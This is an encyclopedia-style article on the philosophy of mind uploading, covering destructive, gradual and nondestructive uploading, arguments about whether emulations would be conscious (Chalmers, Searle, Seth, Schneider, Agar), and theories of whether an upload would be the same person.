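# Personal identity and consciousness in the debate over mind uploading

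## What mind uploading is, and the two questions about survival

Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind from a biological brain to a computer or other artificial hardware. The technology to attempt it does not exist. The idea interests philosophers because anyone considering the procedure would face two unsettled philosophical questions: what kinds of things can be conscious, and what makes someone the same person over time.

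Most proposals rely on emulation. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) use "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outputs by any means, and "emulation" for one that matches them by reproducing the system's internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model that has learned from somebody's diary. It could write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

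### Three forms of uploading

The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes three forms in enough detail to argue about.

In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain and cut it into thin slices, which destroys it. They record, layer by layer, where the neurons and other relevant components are and how they connect, then load this information into a computer model that simulates how neurons behave. Many people expect this method to become feasible before other kinds of uploading.

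Gradual uploading replaces the brain part by part. In nanotransfer, the version that philosophers discuss most, a device (perhaps a tiny robot) attaches to a single neuron and learns to simulate its behaviour and connections. Once the simulation is good enough, the device replaces the neuron, possibly leaving the cell's receptors and effectors in place and transferring the processing to a computer by radio. The process repeats until every neuron has been replaced. The patient could stay awake throughout. Nanotransfer destroys the original brain as completely as slicing does, but gradually.

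Nondestructive uploading leaves the original brain alive and working. It would require a scanner similar to functional MRI but precise enough to capture the dynamics of neurons and synapses, and Chalmers did not foresee one soon. Nanotransfer devices might also work, if they learned what each neuron does without replacing it. Afterward there are two candidates for being the patient, one in a body and one in a computer.

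In one variant of uploading, a brain might spend decades in cold storage before being scanned. Chalmers also considers reconstructive uploading, in which a future superintelligence rebuilds a person from records such as brain scans, videos, writings and other people's testimony. Would an Einstein rebuilt this way be Einstein himself, waking as if from a long coma, or only a copy?

Actual brain emulation has progressed about as far as the fruit fly. Zanichelli and colleagues found that complete synapse-level wiring maps existed only for small animals, that no whole brain had been recorded at single-neuron resolution, and that the largest human sample was about one cubic millimetre. Since then, in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) have run a fly's wiring diagram inside a simulated body, using 172,433 simulated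 neurons and no training. The simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources in their test arenas, compared with 18% for a rewired version. Some pathways failed because a wiring diagram omits features such as electrical synapses and ongoing neural activity.

Philosophers mostly set such gaps aside and ask about an emulation that leaves out nothing relevant. They reason that if even a perfect emulation would not preserve the person, the engineering hardly matters.

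### Would it be conscious, and would it be me?

Chalmers writes that the key question for a person about to be uploaded is whether they will survive. He divides this into two questions, whether the upload will be conscious and whether it will be that same person.

A being is conscious, in the sense at issue, if it has subjective experiences, meaning that there is something it is like for it to see or to feel pain. If all that remained of a person were an upload with no experiences, that person would arguably no longer exist, however well the upload imitated them. A lack of consciousness would therefore more or less rule out survival, but a conscious upload might still not be the original person.

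Chalmers explains why with an identical twin. Suppose he has a twin whose brain and body match his molecule for molecule. Their brains have the same organisation and they have the same conscious states, but they are still two people. Chalmers would survive the twin's death, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead, and the twin's survival would be at most some consolation to him.

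The twins are qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but not numerically identical, meaning one and the same thing. People ordinarily care about numerical identity when they ask whether they will be alive next year. A proof that an upload duplicated someone's mental life in every detail would therefore not settle whether the upload was that person, one way or the other. The twin never got his memories from Chalmers, whereas an upload would get its memories from the original brain, and on some theories of identity that difference is decisive.

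### Theories of consciousness

No theory of consciousness is generally accepted, and no instrument can detect it. The division that matters for uploading is between functionalism and the biological view. Functionalists hold that a system's causal organisation determines whether it is conscious, so silicon would do as well as neurons if the parts interacted in the right way. On the biological view, consciousness depends on living or brain-like matter, and running the right program is not enough.

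The test case for both is a functional isomorph, a system whose parts have the same causal organisation as a brain's, whatever they are made of. In a perfect upload, each neuron, and any other cell or smaller component that turned out to matter, would have a computational counterpart that gave the same outputs for the same inputs. This assumes that what neurons do is computable. If part of it is not, no program can be a functional isomorph of a brain, and functionalism would give people no reason to expect to live on as software.

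Chalmers sides with the functionalists. He concedes that we have no idea how a silicon system could be conscious, but points out that we have no idea how a neural one could be either. He also gives a positive argument based on replacing neurons one at a time.

### Theories of personal identity

Views of what a person needs to survive range between two extremes. One requires exactly the same matter, so losing a molecule from the brain would end a life. Chalmers suspects that nobody believes this. The other requires only the same sort of conscious states, so it should make no important difference to a man whether a killer picks him or his twin. Nearly everyone looks for some kind of continuity between these extremes.

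On the psychological view, a person persists through continuity of memory, character and other mental states, with later states arising from earlier ones in the right way. An upload that is conscious and remembers the patient's life therefore has a good claim to be the patient. On the biological view of identity, a person persists only while a brain or living organism does, so the upload is not the patient. This view is separate from the biological view of consciousness. Someone could hold it and still accept that uploads are conscious and are people with rights, but believe that each is a new person who began to exist when the machine was switched on.

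Further-fact theorists think that identity consists in something beyond bodily and psychological continuity, perhaps an immaterial soul. If they are right, someone could know everything about the patient's brain and the upload's memories and still not know whether the patient had survived.

Closest-continuer theorists say that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, provided it is close enough. Whether an upload is the original person therefore depends on whether a closer continuer exists. After destructive uploading, the upload is the closest continuer, so the person lives on in the computer. After nondestructive uploading, the person in the original body is closer, so the upload is somebody else, even if it is exactly the same as in the destructive case.

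Patternism is the transhumanist form of the psychological view, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil is its best-known advocate. Patternists think a person is a computational pattern. The atoms in a body are replaced over the years while their arrangement persists, so patternists argue that the pattern could also move to new hardware. The twin is a difficult case for this view because two brains can have the same pattern.

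### The four camps

Chalmers calls people optimists if they think the upload would be the same person as the original, and pessimists if they think it would not. Optimists see destructive uploading as a way of surviving, while pessimists see it as death followed by the activation of a replica. Some people are pessimists because they doubt that the upload would be conscious, and others because they think it would be conscious but a different person.

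Selective optimists think that a person could survive gradual uploading but not scan-and-copy uploading. They give weight to the intermediate stages of gradual uploading, in which old and new parts work together as one system. Scan-and-copy uploading has no such stages. Chalmers is close to this view but does not fully share it. He is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, and he also leans towards optimism about destructive uploading, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate before undergoing it.

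The remaining camp holds that numerical identity is not what matters in survival. Derek Parfit defended this view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he argued that what matters is psychological continuity, which one person could in principle have with two later people at once. His examples included a teletransporter, which destroys a traveller and builds a molecule-for-molecule duplicate out of new matter. Parfit did not discuss uploading, but Chalmers applies his reasoning to it.

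### What philosophers believe

The teletransporter has also become a standard survey question. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report the results of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 of the 7,685 invited philosophers completed. On personal identity, 43.7% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view, 19.1% a biological view and 14.9% a further-fact view. On the teletransporter, 35.2% said survival and 40.1% said death.

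Respondents were more pessimistic about uploading. Of the roughly 1,016 philosophers who answered that question, 279 (27.5%) said survival, 551 (54.2%) said death and 187 (18.4%) gave some other answer. The sample is smaller because the survey assigned the question to a random sixth of respondents and left it optional for the rest. This seems to have had little effect on the results, since the proportions answering survival and death were much the same within the random sixth.

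The gap between the two machines probably reflects doubts about consciousness. A teletransporter produces a living brain, so people who think consciousness must be biological have no reason on that ground to refuse it, but they do have a reason to refuse uploading. Asked about future AI systems, 39.2% of respondents accepted that some would be conscious and 26.8% rejected it. Still, answers on uploading and the teletransporter were strongly correlated, at 0.65, which suggests that views about identity explain much of both. The survey does not show how many of the 551 expected the upload to be conscious but a different person, and how many expected it not to be conscious at all. Its wording, "brain replaced by digital emulation", also leaves open whether the replacement is gradual, so respondents who think survival depends on this had no obvious answer to choose.

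A philosopher's theory of identity is a good but far from perfect guide to their verdict on the teletransporter. Chalmers breaks down the results of the first PhilPapers Survey, which covered 931 philosophers in 2009. Among those who favoured a psychological view, 67% thought that the traveller survives and 22% that the traveller dies. The split was 12% to 70% among those with a biological view, and 33% to 47% among further-fact theorists.

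The headline figures from 2009 and 2020 are not directly comparable, so the difference between them doesn't by itself show that philosophers changed their minds. Chalmers reports 38% for survival and 31% for death in 2009. The 2020 survey reached a much broader population and made it easier to endorse several answers. Its headline percentages also exclude people who skipped a question or did not know the issue, while the 2009 percentages include them. Bourget and Chalmers correct for these differences by restricting the 2020 results to comparable departments and counting answers the same way in both years.

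| Answer | 2009, like for like | 2020, like for like | 2020, headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological view | 33.6% | 37.0% | 43.7% |
| Biological view | 16.9% | 15.3% | 19.1% |
| Further-fact view | 12.2% | 11.6% | 14.9% |
| Teletransporter: survival | 36.2% | 36.0% | 35.2% |
| Teletransporter: death | 31.1% | 34.3% | 40.1% |

On that footing survival barely moved, and it stayed narrowly ahead of death.

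People with a practical stake in the question are more hopeful. Biostasis is the long-term preservation of people, usually at very low temperatures or with chemical fixatives, in the hope of reviving them later. Emulation is one proposed means of revival. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) invited 46 people who work in the field to answer a questionnaire, and 22 did. Asked whether an optimal whole brain emulation would be genuine revival, with continuity of experience, 13 (59%) mostly or fully expected it would and 3 (14%) leaned that way. One was unsure, one leaned against, and 4 (18%) mostly or fully expected it would not.

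The sample was only 22 people, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that practitioners are likely to be more optimistic about biostasis than scientists at large. They also cite a 2023 survey of cryonicists, in which only about half felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. One of the 22 argued that a faithful emulation of someone keen on uploading would still sound keen, simply because it was faithful, and that an emulation of a sceptic would wake up dismayed. If so, asking the upload whether it had survived would mostly reveal what the original believed about uploading.

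## Would an uploaded mind be conscious?

A faithful emulation would say that it was conscious whether or not it was, so an upload's testimony would be no better a guide to consciousness than to survival. Philosophers have therefore argued from imagined cases. In the one that has supported functionalism most, surgeons replace a brain's neurons one at a time.

### The fading-consciousness argument

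Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, begins by defining a system's functional organisation. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.) A description of this organisation lists the system's components, the states each can be in, the rules by which each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on outside inputs, and similar rules for the system's outputs. It does not specify what the components are made of. It must be detailed enough to fix everything the system is disposed to do, and Chalmers expects the level of single neurons to suffice for a brain.

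He then supposes, for the sake of argument, that material does matter. There could then be a robot, made of silicon chips, that had exactly his functional organisation but no experiences. A long series of intermediate systems connects Chalmers to the robot. In the first, a chip replaces one neuron. Transducers convert incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital form, and the chip uses them to compute and produce the signals the neuron would have sent. In the next system, chips replace two neighbouring neurons and exchange digital signals directly. By the end, no biochemistry is left. Every chip does what its neuron did, so every system in the series behaves just as Chalmers does.

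If replacing every neuron with a chip would end consciousness, then consciousness must disappear somewhere along the series. If it disappeared at a single step, swapping one neuron and its chip back and forth would turn a whole field of experience on and off. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe. Any particular threshold would be arbitrary, and the known fundamental laws of nature contain no such jumps. One could also replace the critical neuron piece by piece, until a few molecules made the difference between a rich inner life and none.

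Alternatively, consciousness might fade. Chalmers imagines Joe, a system partway along the series, at a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise and his throbbing head, because he behaves as Chalmers would. But he experiences only tepid pink, a distant rumble and the mildest twinge. He sincerely judges that his experiences are vivid, and nothing could correct him. Chalmers thinks such an error is implausible because Joe is rational and attentive, and in every familiar case such beings are generally right about their own experience.

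If consciousness neither disappears suddenly nor fades, it stays throughout, and the robot is conscious. Chalmers concludes that consciousness is an organisational invariant, meaning that systems with the same causal organisation have the same conscious states, whatever they are made of. To show that the robot's conscious states would also be the same as the original's, he uses a companion case in which a switch passes control back and forth between brain tissue and a silicon duplicate. If the two produced different experiences, the colours the subject experiences would change with each switch without the subject noticing.

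Chalmers offers this as an argument from plausibility. He accepts that fading is logically possible, and claims only that we have good reason not to expect it in the actual world. He also predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly silicon brains who behave normally, few will seriously think that these friends and relatives lack consciousness. He is probably right, but people would think the same even if their friends and relatives were not conscious.

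The fading qualia argument relies on it being implausible that Joe could be so wrong about his own experience. The philosopher Ned Block thinks this begs the question, as Seth reports in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. If experience depends on biology, then experience should change as the biology is replaced, but the person need not notice the change. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, makes a similar point about the switching case. If the signal reaching the front of the brain is exactly the same before and after the switch, it is not absurd for introspection to miss a real difference.

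Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, agrees that Joe's predicament would be bizarre and tries to avoid it by supposing that an experience is a particular pattern of activity across a whole brain, much as water is H2O and not just any drinkable liquid. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is still a pattern of brain activity. In the middle of the series, it is therefore indeterminate whether Joe has the full, vivid experience, but he definitely has no other. So at no stage is he definitely misreporting a faded experience, and no single replacement definitely ends his consciousness.

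This works only if each experience belongs to the brain as a whole and there can be borderline cases of being conscious. Mogensen calls both assumptions plausible but controversial. The second is hard to imagine from a first-person perspective, because it means there could be a headache with no fact about whether anyone felt it. Someone who holds the biological view can accept that possibility or accept that Joe is badly wrong about himself, and both options are uncomfortable but not contradictory.

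### Searle's room and Searle's patient

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argues against the idea that the right program is enough for a mind. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't understand, and a rulebook in English for matching some symbols with others by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle infers that running a program is never enough for understanding.

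The usual answer is that the man is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands. Searle replies that if the man memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

In another reply to Searle, which is closer to uploading, the program simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the computer with a man working a set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. The man produces answers in Chinese by turning the right taps in the right order. Searle thinks it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He argues that the pipes reproduce the formal pattern of the firings, but not the power of real neurons to cause mental states. Chalmers answers, much as he does about silicon, that neurons produce consciousness even though they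 seem no more likely to do so than pipes.

Searle also accuses his opponents of confusing simulation with duplication. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched, he argues, so there is no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. Chalmers replies that a simulation preserves organisational invariants, such as being a computer, but not properties like wetness. A simulated computer therefore really is a computer, and if consciousness is also an organisational invariant, a good enough simulation of a conscious brain will be conscious. This answers the rainstorm example but gives no new reason to think that consciousness is an organisational invariant. Chalmers relies on the replacement argument to establish that.

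In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle gives his own version of neuron replacement. Doctors treat a patient who is going blind by putting silicon chips into his visual cortex and then, as his brain keeps deteriorating, into the rest of it. Searle thinks several outcomes are conceivable. The patient's mental life might carry on as before. His mind might survive while his body slowly became paralysed, and he might hear the doctors discuss unplugging him. Or his experience might shrink while his behaviour stayed normal. In that case, when the doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees, he wants to cry out that he is going totally blind, but hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me."

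| | Chalmers's replacement case | Searle's shrinking case |
|---|---|---|
| What the chips match | Each neuron's inputs and outputs | The whole nervous system's inputs and outputs |
| What the patient says | That he sees red | That he sees red |
| What the patient experiences | Red, as before | Less and less, and finally nothing |
| What the patient thinks | That he sees red | That he is going blind |

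A doctor could not use a behavioural test to tell which of these had happened, because both philosophers stipulate that the patient's behaviour stays normal.

The cases differ in what the chips have to match. In Searle's, they only have to match the patient's outward behaviour, so what remains of his brain can still support horrified thoughts that no longer affect what he says. In Chalmers's, every component does just what it would have done anyway, so the thought "I am going blind" would have to occur without making any difference to any part of the system. That is why Joe, unlike Searle's patient, never notices anything. The two arguments also have different aims. Searle wants to show that it is conceptually possible to have normal behaviour without a mind. Chalmers can grant that, because his claim is about what would happen under the actual laws of nature.

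Searle accepted that something without neurons might be conscious. In 1980 he allowed that an artefact might think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), he wrote that, for all we know, silicon chips might suffice. Two years later he called it "empirically absurd" to suppose that silicon alone could duplicate the causal powers of neurons, but he presented this as a factual claim that thought experiments could not establish.

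### Could silicon do a neuron's job?

Chalmers openly assumes that functional isomorphs are possible in order to ask whether they would be conscious. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci disputes this assumption in his reply, *Mind Uploading: A Philosophical Counter-Analysis* (2014), and gives four reasons for doubting that uploads would be conscious. The legal scholar John Danaher assessed those reasons in an essay for IEET, a technology-ethics think tank.

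Pigliucci begins with the computational theory of mind, the view that mental processes are computations. Jerry Fodor helped found the theory but later argued that it fits only the mind's specialised "modular" processes, not its "global" ones, and Pigliucci counts consciousness as global. Danaher fairly criticises this use of Fodor as "little more than a bare appeal to authority", since Pigliucci gives none of Fodor's reasoning and does not mention that Steven Pinker published a reply.

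Pigliucci also accuses computationalists of misusing the Church–Turing thesis, as he had already done at greater length on his blog (Pigliucci 2013). The thesis holds that a Turing machine, an idealised digital computer, can carry out any procedure that a person could carry out by mechanically following rules. It does not imply that a Turing machine can simulate every physical system, and whether one could simulate a brain is an open question. Danaher finds this point weak, because a mind might run on some broader kind of mechanism than a digital computer. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers responds similarly to another critic, arguing that if brains exploit noncomputational processes, engineers could presumably exploit them too. Both replies support the possibility of conscious machines in general more than they support uploading. If a mind needed such a machine, uploading it would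 require a new kind of hardware, and loading a scan into a computer would not be enough.

Pigliucci's other two reasons are objections to functionalism. One is that people mistake simulation for function. A computer model of photosynthesis, for example, can't turn sunlight into food. The other is that chemistry limits what can act as a neuron. Neurons have to grow, form synapses and respond to chemical signals, and in Pigliucci's words "not just any chemical will do". Danaher takes both objections seriously. Nobody knows which of the brain's mechanisms a functional isomorph would have to include. If engineers copied all of them, they would just have built another biological brain, but if they left some out, they might lose the one that consciousness depends on. They can check from outside that an artificial heart does everything a heart needs to do, but they can't check for consciousness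 that way. This ignorance justifies doubt about conscious uploads but doesn't show that they are impossible, and Pigliucci himself calls the question empirical.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives two biological examples of why neurons would be hard to replace with silicon. The first, from the philosopher Rosa Cao, is that many neurons use nitric oxide as a signal. It diffuses freely through cell membranes, so silicon replacements would have to detect it at an infeasible number of places. The second is that neurons fire some of their spikes to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging molecules, which ties their signalling to their metabolism. Seth also cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who infers that a brain with silicon parts would inevitably work and behave differently. If so, Chalmers's series of identically behaving systems could never exist, and nobody would have to explain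 how Joe could be so wrong.

These difficulties are worse for physical chips than for software. A program can model nitric oxide spreading through simulated tissue, though this takes more computing power. Seth points out that digital computers can only approximate continuous processes. But brains are noisy, and an error smaller than the noise might not affect what a person thinks or does. Still, the biology shows how demanding Chalmers's assumption is. Mogensen notes that organisational invariance could hold even if only neurons and similar cells could make up an isomorph. In that case, the principle would not help anyone hoping to upload.

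Seth also draws on the idea of mortal computation, which is computation that cannot be separated from the particular hardware performing it. Ordinary software runs the same on any suitable machine, but only because computers constantly use energy to correct errors. Seth argues that brains use too little energy to work this way. In *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, Wang applies the idea to uploading and concludes that consciousness depends on energy-dissipating processes in one physical system, and that no copy of the system's structure could continue those processes. The brain's low energy use is good evidence about how it works, but weaker evidence that a less efficient machine could not produce the same result.

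### Hardware and life

Integrated information theory provides a separate reason to doubt that an emulation on an ordinary computer would be conscious. On this theory, which the neuroscientist Christof Koch defends in *The Feeling of Life Itself* (2019), consciousness depends on how far a system's physical parts act on one another as an integrated whole, so what matters is the wiring of the hardware rather than the program it runs. Koch therefore holds that a conventional computer would not be conscious even if it ran a perfect brain emulation. A blog post, *Michael Graziano on mind uploading* (2019), objects that Koch is too quick to dismiss the view that reproducing the brain's causal structure at some level would be enough for consciousness. It also raises the possibility of neuromorphic hardware, built with physical counterparts of neurons and synapses.

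A defender of the theory could accept that Chalmers's robot is conscious, since it has one chip for every neuron, but deny that an emulation on a single conventional computer is. But one could then extend the series by merging the robot's chips one by one into a central computer while its behaviour stayed the same. The defender would have to say what happened to the robot's experience as the chips were merged, and would face the same unattractive choices as before.

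Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. In his view, brains generate experience while keeping bodies alive. The most basic experiences are moods, hunger and the feeling of being alive, and they depend on how the brain perceives the body from within. A computer has no life to maintain, so such feelings would have nothing to be about. Seth does not insist that consciousness requires carbon, and he thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more lifelike.

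Even if feelings arose because they helped keep organisms alive, it doesn't follow that only living things can have them. Hearts also evolved to keep animals alive, and a mechanical pump can do a heart's work. A functionalist could add that a good emulation would include a simulated body with a metabolism to regulate. Seth would say that a simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive, which would return the dispute to Searle's point that a simulated rainstorm gets nothing wet.

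### Schneider's chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks that argument alone won't settle whether silicon can support consciousness. In *Artificial You* (2019), she recommends a "wait and see" approach, withholding judgment until there is something to test, because the answer may depend on the chips and designs engineers develop. She has sounded more certain about uploading itself. Nautilus' *Would You Have Any Cosmetic Neurology Done?* quotes her as saying, "You wouldn't be conscious, and it wouldn't be you."

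In the test she proposes, surgeons bypass a small part of a volunteer's brain that supports consciousness and connect a chip to do its work, while the volunteer stays awake and reports any change. If some part of experience disappears, that chip has failed, and the engineers try another design. If every design fails, that suggests silicon may be the wrong material. If one succeeds, chips of that type can support consciousness, at least inside a human brain, but a machine made of them would still need the right architecture to be conscious.

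The philosophers David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel point out that a perfect functional substitute would send the rest of the brain exactly the signals that the original tissue would have sent. The volunteer would therefore report that nothing had changed, whether or not anything had, and someone who already doubted that silicon could support consciousness would have no reason to trust the report. A faulty chip might lead the volunteer to report a loss of experience, but the fault, rather than the silicon, could explain the loss. The test could still guide the design of brain implants, since a volunteer who reports going half blind gives surgeons good reason to stop.

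### Agar's wager

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 experts in digital-minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that digital minds, meaning computer systems with subjective experience, are possible in principle. People who choose to study digital minds are probably more inclined than most to think them possible. The question covered any computer system, so a respondent could answer 90% and still think a particular emulation is much less likely to be conscious.

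In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that even a modest doubt about whether an uploaded mind would be conscious is enough to make uploading a mistake. He takes the doubt from Searle and models his argument on Pascal's wager. He expects that by the time destructive uploading is available, medicine will also be able to extend ordinary lives, so refusing will not mean an early death.

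| | If uploads can be conscious | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | A longer life with enhanced abilities | Death |
| Decline | A good biological life | A good biological life |

Agar thinks the potential gain from uploading is too small to justify the risk. Uploading could give someone a better life, but they might lose everything. If they decline, they keep a life worth having whether or not an upload would be conscious.

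Neil Levy replied in *Searle's Wager* (2011) that a rule against doing anything that might kill you would forbid far too much, including crossing roads and having elective surgery. He also thinks uploading is less likely to mean death than Agar supposes. If the size of the risk matters, the choice depends on the probability *p* that the upload is not conscious, the value *V* of the biological life given up and the value *U* of life as an upload. Leaving aside doubts about identity, uploading is the better bet when (1 − *p*) × *U* is greater than *V*. If *U* is twice *V*, the break-even point is *p* = 50%.

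Agar's conclusion is therefore reasonable for a healthy person with good medical care and serious doubts about machine consciousness, but it does not extend to someone who is dying. For a patient with a week to live, *V* is close to zero, and uploading is the better bet unless the patient is almost certain that uploads are not conscious. A person whose brain goes into cold storage after legal death has even less to lose by having it scanned, apart from the chance that someone will later find a way to revive the brain.

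## Is the upload you, or a copy of you?

Those calculations leave out doubts about identity. Suppose uploads are conscious, and an upload of a man called Dave would think, feel and remember just as Dave does. Dave could still wonder whether he would be the one having those experiences.

### The argument from nondestructive uploading

Chalmers starts with a case in which Dave's brain survives. Technicians scan Dave and run the emulation, so there are now two conscious beings: BioDave, who has the original brain and body, and DigiDave, the upload. BioDave will naturally think that he is Dave and that DigiDave is a copy. It is natural to agree with him, and to let him keep Dave's possessions and friends. The argument against destructive uploading then needs two premises:

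1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.

It follows that Dave does not survive destructive uploading. The second premise is attractive because the scan and the emulation could be exactly the same in both cases. The only difference is what happens to the original brain, and it is hard to see how destroying one thing could turn another into Dave.

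Pigliucci makes the same argument more bluntly in a passage that Danaher quotes in his IEET essay. If destructive uploading differs from the nondestructive kind only in destroying the original, Pigliucci asks, "how on earth can we avoid the conclusion" that it is suicide or murder? Danaher complains that this adds nothing to Chalmers's version and ignores gradual uploading, which Chalmers thinks offers the best chance of survival. The complaint is fair, but the argument still applies to scan-and-copy uploading, which kills the patient if Pigliucci is right.

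### Schneider's case against patternism

Schneider uses a similar case against patternism in *Artificial You*, in a passage also published in Nautilus as *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019). The pattern is the algorithm a brain computes, which covers perception, attention, memory and reasoning.

Her test case comes from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has a brain condition that could kill him at any moment. A company called Immortex offers to copy his mind into an android, which will take over his possessions and legal identity while the original Jake lives out his days in a colony on the moon. Jake lies down in the scanner, looking forward to his new existence. When the scan ends, he is still there, with the same brain and the same prognosis, and the android has the new existence he paid for.

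Schneider calls this the reduplication problem. The man and the android have the same pattern, so patternists have to say that both are Jake. But they are two people, and at most one of them can be Jake, so having the same pattern is not enough to make someone the same person.

A patternist might respond that survival requires a continuous path through space and time as well as the same pattern. Ordinary people trace such a path. The man who leaves the laboratory and flies to the moon is on a path that goes back to Jake's birth, whereas the android could be Jake only if Jake had jumped instantly from one place to another at the age of 42. On this view, the man on the moon is Jake, which seems right. But Schneider points out that the added requirement rules out uploading as a way to survive. The upload begins in a new place whether or not the original brain still exists, so Immortex could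 honestly sell its customers only a replacement.

Chalmers doubts that objects in general must move along a continuous path. In his 2012 reply to critics, who included Schneider and her co-author Joseph Corabi, he gives the example of Yale University, which moved to New Haven in the 1710s. If a decree made the move, the university changed towns without passing through the places in between. A database can also move between computers this way. But a university's location depends largely on what people decide, and a decree could not move Jake from the moon. A database's users have no reason to care whether they have the same database or a perfect copy.

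In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Olson gives a more basic reason for pessimism. He argues that people are material things, and that a material thing cannot survive having all its matter replaced at once. A stone or a dog, for example, cannot be sent by telegraph. A living body replaces its atoms gradually, but scan-and-copy uploading transfers no matter to the upload. If Olson is right, the upload would not be Dave, and this conclusion does not depend on the BioDave case. Defenders of the psychological view will reply that people differ from stones because their mental lives are what make them the same over time. They still need to explain how something made entirely of matter could persist that way.

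### Survival that depends on someone else

Closest-continuer theorists reject Chalmers's second premise because they think destroying BioDave would make DigiDave the closest continuer. On their theory, a scan that leaves the brain intact is harmless and one that destroys it need not be fatal, which are the answers many people want. People also reason this way about other things. Robert Nozick, who developed the theory, imagined a few members of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers, fleeing to Istanbul and continuing to meet there. They would be the Vienna Circle if nobody else had survived, but not if a larger group had been meeting in America all along.

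The drawback is that Dave's survival depends on facts about someone else. Even if DigiDave knew everything about his own mind and how it came to exist, he would have to find out whether BioDave was alive to know whether he was Dave. Chalmers notes that some people find this unacceptable. The problem is worse if BioDave dies a week after the scan. Either DigiDave becomes Dave because of an event that didn't involve him, or a short delay in destroying the brain determines whether Dave survives.

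Another problem arises if technicians destroy Dave's brain and start two identical emulations. Neither is closer to Dave than the other, so he dies, although either alone would have saved him. Many defenders of the psychological view reach the same result by adding a no-branching rule, on which a later person is Dave only if nobody else is psychologically continuous with him. Olson points out that under this rule, even a harmless brain scan is fatal if someone uses it to create an upload. Martians could secretly do this to a man in the middle of a sentence, and neither his friends nor the new person in his body would notice that he had died.

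Closest-continuer theorists avoid that result by counting BioDave's body in his favour. Olson asks why the body should matter here if Dave can survive destructive uploading without it. One could answer that bodily continuity breaks ties but isn't required for survival. That answer seems designed to produce the right verdict, though, and it doesn't explain why a tie should be fatal.

### One person in several places

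Others deny the first premise and say that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave is alive. The obvious objection is that BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave. If both are Dave, then they are the same person, yet one could be asleep while the other is awake.

Walker's *Personal Identity and Uploading* (2011) avoids the contradiction by distinguishing types from tokens. A page may contain twenty tokens of the word "the", but they all belong to one type. Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* is lost, but the play survives in every copy. Walker thinks personal identity has both a type sense and a token sense. Destructive uploading destroys the token but preserves the type. After nondestructive uploading, BioDave is Dave in both senses and DigiDave only in the type sense, which explains why BioDave has the better claim to be Dave.

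Walker also argues that the type can matter more than the token. Suppose you will have a massive stroke tonight, and aliens offer to make a replica of you with healthy arteries. Only one of the two bodies can survive, and you must choose on purely selfish grounds. Most people Walker has asked would choose the replica, because it would keep more of their memories, personality and beliefs.

This is an informal poll, and people may find it hard to ignore what would be best for their families. The case of Chalmers's twin, who matches him molecule for molecule, is a more serious difficulty. The twin is the same type of person, so in Walker's sense Chalmers would survive his own murder as long as the twin lived. Walker accepts that losing the token is a real loss, but it is probably the loss that matters to someone afraid of dying.

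Michael Cerullo defends the bolder view that one stream of consciousness can branch and continue in both BioDave and DigiDave. He notes that people can survive the removal of one brain hemisphere, and he thinks that when surgeons cut most of the connections between the hemispheres, the patient ends up with two conscious selves. He argues that if either hemisphere could continue the person alone, the presence of the other should not prevent it. He proposes that consciousness continues in anything that has at least half of the original's psychological structure.

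On this view, Dave's survival no longer depends on what happens to a rival. But Cerullo has to give up the usual meaning of numerical identity, since two different people cannot both be the same thing as Dave. The philosopher William Bauer replies that Cerullo has not justified branching identity, and that it makes no better sense of branching cases than Parfit's view does. The neurological evidence doesn't settle the matter either, because even if surgery does divide a mind, one can say that one person became two without saying that each is the original.

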